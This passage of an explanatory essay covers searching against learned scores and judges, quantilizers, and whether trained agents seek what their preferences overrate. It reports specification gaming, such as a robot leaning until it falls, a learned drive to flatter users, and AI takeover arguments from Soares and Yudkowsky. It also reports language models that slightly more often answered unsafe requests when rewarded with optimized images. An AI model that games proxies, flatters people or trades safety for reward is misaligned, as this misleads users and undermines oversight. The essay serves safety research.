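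A separate analysis of one kind of error allowed only movements that the simulator predicted would be safe. The number of unsafe movements selected still rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. No filter based on the simulator's predictions could have caught these movements, because the simulator had predicted they were all safe.

### Searching against several judges

Afrin and Shihab calculate how much protection averaging several judges' scores gives against a search. If each of J judges has errors with variance σ² and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the variance of the averaged error is

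v = σ²[1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

If the tails of the averaged error are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v, best-of-n overstates the winner's quality by at most √(2v ln n) on average, not counting any offset shared by all answers. The limits below are for σ = 1.

| Judges | Limit at n = 100 | Limit at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3.03 | 4.29 |
| Five, independent errors | 1.36 | 1.92 |
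| Five, correlation 0.5 | 2.35 | 3.32 |
| Any number, correlation 0.5 | At least 2.15 | At least 3.03 |

Squaring n raises the limit by only about 41%. But when the judges share errors, adding more judges soon stops helping. An unlimited panel of judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 has the same limit at n = 10,000 as a single judge at n = 100.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that it is impossible to tell from the judges' scores alone how large the shared error is. If every judge gives an answer two extra points, the scores look exactly as they would if the answer were two points better. Detecting the error requires an outside measure of quality, such as a program that checks the answer.

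The average loss in quality compared with the best answer available is at most twice the limit on overstatement. Quality need not fall as n grows, because the best available answer also improves. The guarantees also hold for a search that learns from earlier scores, but only if the errors remain equally well behaved given everything the search has seen. A search that has found a flaw in the judges and keeps returning to it would violate this condition.

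### Stopping early and settling for enough

One way to limit a search is to stop it early, which works if someone can measure true quality along the way or reasonably guess how far the score is reliable. Waiting for the learned score to level off doesn't work, since in the rubric experiment the score kept rising long after quality had peaked.

Another approach is satisficing, or accepting any option that scores above a threshold. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) proposes this for secondary goals such as harmlessness, arguing that a higher score often adds nothing once an answer is good enough. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) found some support for this. The study grouped responses by their score from a safety reward model and used GPT-4 to judge whether each was safe. The share of safe responses rose steeply as scores approached the threshold,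 then levelled off at about 90%. Searching for higher scores would have improved safety little, and the paper predicted that it would make the reasoning worse.

Suppose a search on the open-ended gradient draws from the standard normal base and accepts the first x above 2. It takes about 44 draws on average, and the accepted x averages 2.37. Unlike in best-of-n, a larger budget doesn't raise this average, because the search stops at the first x above 2.

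A threshold doesn't determine which acceptable option the search will find. If the threshold is 2, gradient ascent with large steps might jump from 1 to 50. Accepting the first draw that exceeds the threshold is safer because the option comes from the base distribution.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor made this idea precise with the quantilizer while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. A quantilizer ranks the outputs of a base distribution by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. Accepting the first draw above 2 is the same as using a quantilizer with q = 0.023, because 2.3% of the base distribution lies above 2.

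MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, gives its main guarantee: a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost of the base distribution. To see why, let b(y) be the base probability of output y, and let c(y) be a hidden cost that is never negative. The quantilizer discards every output outside the top fraction and divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they add up to 1. No output's probability can therefore rise above b(y)/q, and

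expected cost = Σ (probability of y) × c(y) ≤ Σ [b(y)/q] × c(y) = (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution

Suppose one output in 10,000 is a disaster with a harm of 1,000, so the base distribution has an expected harm of 0.1. In the worst case, the disasters have the highest scores. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 then has an expected harm of 1, and one with q = 0.01 has an expected harm of 10. A perfect maximizer always picks a disaster, so its expected harm is 1,000.

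Best-of-n has a similar guarantee. An output can win only if at least one of the n draws produces it, so neither its probability nor the expected cost can rise by more than a factor of n. Best-of-10 and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore have the same limit, a factor of 10, but the quantilizer reaches a higher average x on the open-ended gradient (1.75 compared with 1.54). Gradient ascent has no such guarantee, because it can settle on an output with almost no base probability.

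The guarantee is only useful if the base distribution is fairly safe. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples, one of them rotten, but also asks how to estimate the expected error. If a tenth of the apples are rotten and the rotten ones all look delicious, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 might pick a rotten one every time.

The cost must also never be negative, so whatever the score leaves out can only make an output worse. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that a weaker guarantee still holds if the score can underrate outputs by a limited amount. If the score can overrate outputs only by a limited amount but underrate them by any amount, either imitating the base distribution or fully optimizing the score gives a better guarantee than quantilization. If neither error is limited, only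 imitation has a guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using human players' games as the base distribution. In one task, a one-legged robot was meant to hop forward but received points for leaning forward. A system trained to maximize those points leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than the maximizers on the true goals of all three tasks, but only one quantilizer, with q = 0.01 on the hopping task, did substantially better than plain imitation. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey notes that the trained systems only approximated the quantilizers in the theory, so these results don't contradict the proof, but they suggest that the proof's conditions are a poor guide to where quantilizing will help.

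Repeated choices weaken the guarantee. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes six choices, each can raise the probability of a particular option tenfold, so a particular sequence can become a million times as likely. This matters if the harm comes from the combination, as when six harmless-looking instructions together delete a company's records. Choosing among complete sequences keeps the factor at ten, but the system must generate and score whole plans before it acts.

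## Whether a trained agent searches for what its own preferences score highest

A quantilizer searches because its designer built it to. The sixth premise is about an agent that acquires preferences during training and then, without having been built to search, looks for whatever those preferences score highest. Training might produce such an agent, or one that does well without searching.

### Training, reacting and planning

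Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, but they ignore a visible leak if someone has silenced it. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky mention this in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Natural selection shaped the behaviour by favouring beavers whose dams held, but the beaver itself needs only a policy, a rule that turns each situation into an action. Like a pigeon pecking at green light, it can respond more strongly to some stimuli than to others without searching for the one that would produce the strongest response.

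A human engineer might mend the same dam by planning. The engineer imagines several repairs, predicts how each would turn out, and picks the best. A planner applies its preferences to options that don't exist yet, so it can choose one that nobody presented.

In AI, the training process corresponds to natural selection. It is an optimizer because it changes a network until the network's actions score well. That optimization ends when training does, and the resulting network may react like the beaver or plan like the engineer. The sixth premise holds only for a planner that looks for the outcome it rates highest. A reactive policy can still do something extreme in a new situation, but we would have to predict that from how the policy generalizes, not from where its preferences peak.

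### Proxies and new options

Soares and Yudkowsky, both of MIRI, expect advanced AI systems to plan and to have preferences their makers never intended. They compare training to the evolution of squirrels, which hoard nuts without knowing why. Understanding winter and storing food on purpose would require a much more sophisticated brain, so the compulsion to hoard evolved first. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in training, similarly tends to keep whatever improves behaviour soonest. Soares and Yudkowsky think language models acquired something like a drive to flatter users in this way. The training data also fit more than one target, such as helping people and getting people to say they have been helped.

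A drive learned like this is a proxy for the target, because the two went together in training. For our ancestors, sweetness was a proxy for nutrition, and nutrition for having children. Then people learned to make new foods, and the tastiest ones were unhealthy. Soares and Yudkowsky expect an AI's drives to stop leading to their target in the same way, once the AI has the intelligence and technology to create options that did not exist in training. They conclude that a superintelligent AI would pursue something pointless by human standards and that human extinction would be a side effect. Whether extinction would follow also depends on how much power the AI would have.

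The argument assumes an AI that acts on its drives, can create the new options, is free to do so, and goes looking for them. It doesn't depend on peak shift or on a curve that keeps rising, as the book's example of sucralose illustrates. This sweetener is roughly 600 times as sweet as sugar and supplies practically no calories. Suppose one of the café's customers likes lemonade best with 80 grams of sugar per litre, which is what the café has always served, and likes it less when it is any sweeter. This customer's gradient has an interior peak exactly on a familiar stimulus. But about 0.13 grams of sucralose would make a litre taste just as sweet, with about 320 fewer kilocalories. The calories can fall almost to zero while the sweetness stays at its peak because the customer's taste doesn't depend on calories.

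Experiments on peak shift therefore neither support the argument nor count against it. It matters more who did the searching. Most people who eat junk food did not invent it. Food companies tried recipes and kept the ones that sold. Junk food is good evidence that people will choose a superstimulus, meaning a stimulus that draws a stronger response than any natural one, after someone else has made it, but weaker evidence that a person with a sweet tooth will set out to design one. Soares and Yudkowsky could reply that an advanced AI might both design a superstimulus and choose it. They also grant that knowing about nutrition sometimes changes what people eat, so people don't always act on a drive even when they could easily satisfy it.

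### What reward does during training

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, has made two arguments that bear on the sixth premise. The first, from 2022, is that trained agents do not in general pursue reward. In policy gradient methods, a common family of training methods, the agent doesn't use the reward to decide what to do. The reward comes after the agent acts and determines how strongly training reinforces the action and the computations that led to it. Turner therefore thinks it is a mistake to assume, as people often do, that a system trained with rewards will want them and would seize the button that delivers them if it could.

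Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish away. At first the robot puts rubbish away half the time and stands idle almost all the rest, but once in a million tries it presses the button itself. Tidying earns 1 point, idling earns nothing, and pressing the button earns 100. In the simplest policy gradient method, the average push that training gives an action is proportional to

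probability of the action × (its reward − the average reward)

For tidying, this is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.25. For pressing the button, it is 0.000001 × (100 − 0.5), or about 0.0001. So training initially strengthens tidying about 2,500 times as much as pressing the button, even though the reward for the button is 100 times larger. In a short run, the button will probably have no influence at all, because there is a 99% chance that the robot never presses it in 10,000 tries, and training can't reinforce an action the robot never takes. A planner that knew all three rewards would press the button immediately.

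Some theorems guarantee that a learner will end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward, but they assume it explores every option. Turner points out that real agents don't, just as people can go through life without trying every drug. If a robot trained to collect rubbish later works out that pressing a button gives it reward, it still needs a reason to press it. Training has strengthened its thoughts about rubbish. If it cares about rubbish, it can foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the rubbish where it is.

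Turner argues that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for wanting anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, an agent that likes red things will do as well as one that likes reward. Soares and Yudkowsky largely agree, since their squirrels don't aim to pass on their genes. This is a reason to doubt that an agent will search for reward, but it leaves open whether the agent will search for the reddest object it can find.

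Turner has acknowledged limits to the argument. AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses its actions by calculating which will bring the most reward, pursues reward by definition. Language models are a more practical exception. They are trained on a great deal of text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen. Turner conceded in 2025 that the original argument did not account for this, and regards it as a question for experiments.

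### Planning without looking for the highest score

Turner's second argument challenges the sixth premise. In his example, a mother wants her child to work hard at school. She could give the child a desire for plans that she would rate as hard work, or a desire to work hard. The first desire gives the child a reason to look for ways to fool her, but the second does not. A child with the second desire can still plan. On the way into school, this child might foresee that chatting with friends about a video game will be distracting in maths, and make an excuse to leave. The child has chosen the better of a couple of plans without searching for the one that would produce the strongest possible feeling of diligence.

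Turner concludes that developers should not build agents that aim for high marks from a grader, whether the grader is a person, a network or part of the agent. A search through all possible plans would include those the grader overrates most, and Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand an agent capable of such a search.

The child's planning resembles best-of-n over the few plans that come to mind out of habit, which is a much weaker search than the sixth premise describes.

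Some existing programs, however, do search using a learned value. DeepMind's AlphaZero uses a network to evaluate chess positions and explores many lines of play before it moves. Turner does not expect such a design to pursue reward, and suggests that the share of an agent's computation used for search while it acts probably matters most. But the sixth premise doesn't require a search for reward. AlphaZero looks for moves that lead to positions its own network scores highly, so it fits the premise within chess. It also avoids some of the network's mistakes, because it uses the rules of chess to value a line that ends in checkmate. An agent that plans a business or a scientific project will seldom have such a definite check before it acts.

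A second reply is that more capable agents will search more widely, because a wider search usually finds better plans and training rewards the improvement. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 is bad but scores higher than any good one. An agent that considers five plans has a 0.05% chance of finding such a plan, whereas one that considers 10,000 will probably find one. But an agent that considers only five plans per decision still has a 99% chance of finding at least one over 10,000 decisions. It will choose that plan because it outscores the other four, even though the agent never looked for plans its preferences overrate.

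Turner answers that a planner can also choose what to think about and what to avoid. People who know that a drug is addictive can avoid it because they don't want to become addicts, however good it would feel. This defence works when the planner can recognize the danger in advance. We know the danger of heroin from other people's experience, but we have no such warning about a plan that only looks excellent. Turner accepts that the hard-working child could be fooled, for example by someone who gave the child misleading information, and claims only that the child would not look for ways to be fooled. The disagreement is then partly about how often a capable agent will encounter options that its preferences overrate, and partly about what it will do when it encounters one.

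### Whether language models consult a score

*AI Wellbeing* (2026), a study of 56 AI models by Richard Ren and colleagues at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, examined the second of these questions. To find out what the models preferred, the researchers first showed a model the records of two conversations, presented as if it had taken part in them, and asked which had made it happier or less sad. They made similar comparisons with images and sounds. From many of these forced choices, they fitted a score for each experience, with zero as the boundary between good and bad. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the scores ran from +2.30 for conversations in which a user shared positive personal news to −1.63 for attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules.

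The models also rated their happiness after each conversation from 1 to 7. In *Do bots feel bad?*, a philosophical critique of this and related work, Williams (2026) reports that these ratings had an average correlation of 0.47 with the fitted scores across 42 models, and that the two measures agreed more closely in more capable models. Models also show preferences when they have to do the work they choose. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 language models choose between tasks and then perform them. The models tended to prefer technical jobs to real estate, for instance, and more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences.

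An observer can fit a score to any sufficiently consistent set of choices, whatever mechanism produced them, so consistent choices do not show that a model uses a score to choose. Williams therefore distinguishes a score that only summarizes choices from one that causes them, and only a score that causes choices could guide a search.

The evidence for a score inside the models is suggestive. In twelve of the models, the Center's researchers could predict choices from internal activity with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 84.6% from the fitted scores. But they did not test whether changing that activity would change the choices. Williams describes an experiment in which Gilg and colleagues did test this. They found a pattern of activity that tracked how much a model preferred a task, and strengthening it could make the model choose a task it would otherwise have turned down. The result held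 for one model but not for a larger one. Removing the pattern left ordinary choices essentially unchanged, so it can be only part of what produces them.

Han and colleagues trained a small language model to find its way through a maze, in an experiment Williams also discusses. A pattern inside the model tracked whether things were going well or badly, and pushing that pattern towards "badly" made the model express doubt about its reasoning on maths problems and restart it. Han and colleagues did not report separate values for the different options. A signal like this could prompt an agent to try something else without indicating which alternative is best.

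### Images optimized on a model's preferences

The Center's researchers then searched for the inputs that models would prefer most, which they call euphorics. For images, they started with random noise and used gradient ascent to adjust the pixels. Ren told Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, that the search optimized only whether the model preferred A or B.

A guide to the study, *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), gives figures for a search on Qwen 2.5 VL 72B. The optimized image's score started at about −2, overtook the best natural image after about 75 of the 500 steps, and levelled off near +4.5. The resulting images look like static to people, but the models described them as kittens, baby pandas, smiling faces or a Buddha in a garden. When models ranked images together with 644 written descriptions of events, the optimized images ranked above 97%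 to 100% of the descriptions, including one of cancer being cured.

The images also changed measures that the search had not optimized. The models' average happiness rating rose from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, and their writing became more positive. On a standard set of conversations, the share of experiences that were not clearly negative rose from 79.3% to 96.3%. The models did about as well as before on tests of knowledge, maths and programming, so the images had not just confused them. The Center for AI Safety takes the fact that these measures moved together as evidence that they reflect one underlying property. But an image optimized for one model had little or no effect on another, so each search had found something specific to its own model.

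A search can also produce superstimuli that people can read. The researchers trained a language model to write texts that another model would prefer, and one of these texts described sunlight through leaves, fresh bread and the company of friends. In contrived comparisons, models chose such a text over saving a human life.

Researchers ran all these searches themselves. The results are good evidence that a model's learned preferences can give their highest scores to things far outside its training range, much as bred images can excite a neuron more than any photograph, but they do not show that the model would look for such things.

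Another test came closer by letting a model choose repeatedly among four unlabelled options. One showed it optimized images that it strongly preferred, one showed natural images it liked, one showed natural images it disliked, and one showed images optimized to be as unwelcome as possible. The model had to try each option once in the first four rounds, then could choose freely. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* reports that, over 100 rounds, the three models tested chose the optimized images they preferred as follows:

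| Model | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 VL 32B | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 82% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 78% |

Random choice would have given 25%, and a model that returned to the option at every opportunity would have reached about 97%. This test seems to give models a way to ask for more of what they liked, although Williams criticizes the study for not providing one.

The test shows that these models will go back to a superstimulus they have already seen. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety describes the effect as "strong and repetitive drug-seeking behavior", which fits the return visits but could suggest more than the models did. The researchers had made the images, placed them behind one of four options, and required the model to try that option. The model then had to remember which option led to the images it preferred, but it did not have to infer that such images might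 exist or find a way to get one.

The study contains a little evidence that models will give something up to see more of the images. When the researchers offered the images as a reward for answering unsafe requests, models complied more often, but the difference was usually under 5 percentage points and rarely more than 10. A strong drive to obtain the images should have had a larger effect, unless the models' safety training limited that effect.

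Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, told Gioino that it is unclear whether a model in such a study expresses feelings of its own or plays the character of a helpful assistant. This may not matter for predicting what the model will select as long as it stays in character, because the character's preferences determine the choice either way. A forecast could fail if different instructions brought out a different character.

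The models could not have made the images by the researchers' method, gradient ascent, because it requires access to the network's weights, which a model does not get by answering prompts. Trying random images would have helped little, because the noise that the search started from scored well below ordinary pictures that the model liked. An agent with a copy of its own weights and enough computing power could run the same 500 steps. It would also need a reason to start, and a model gives no sign of having one when it returns to an image that someone has shown it.
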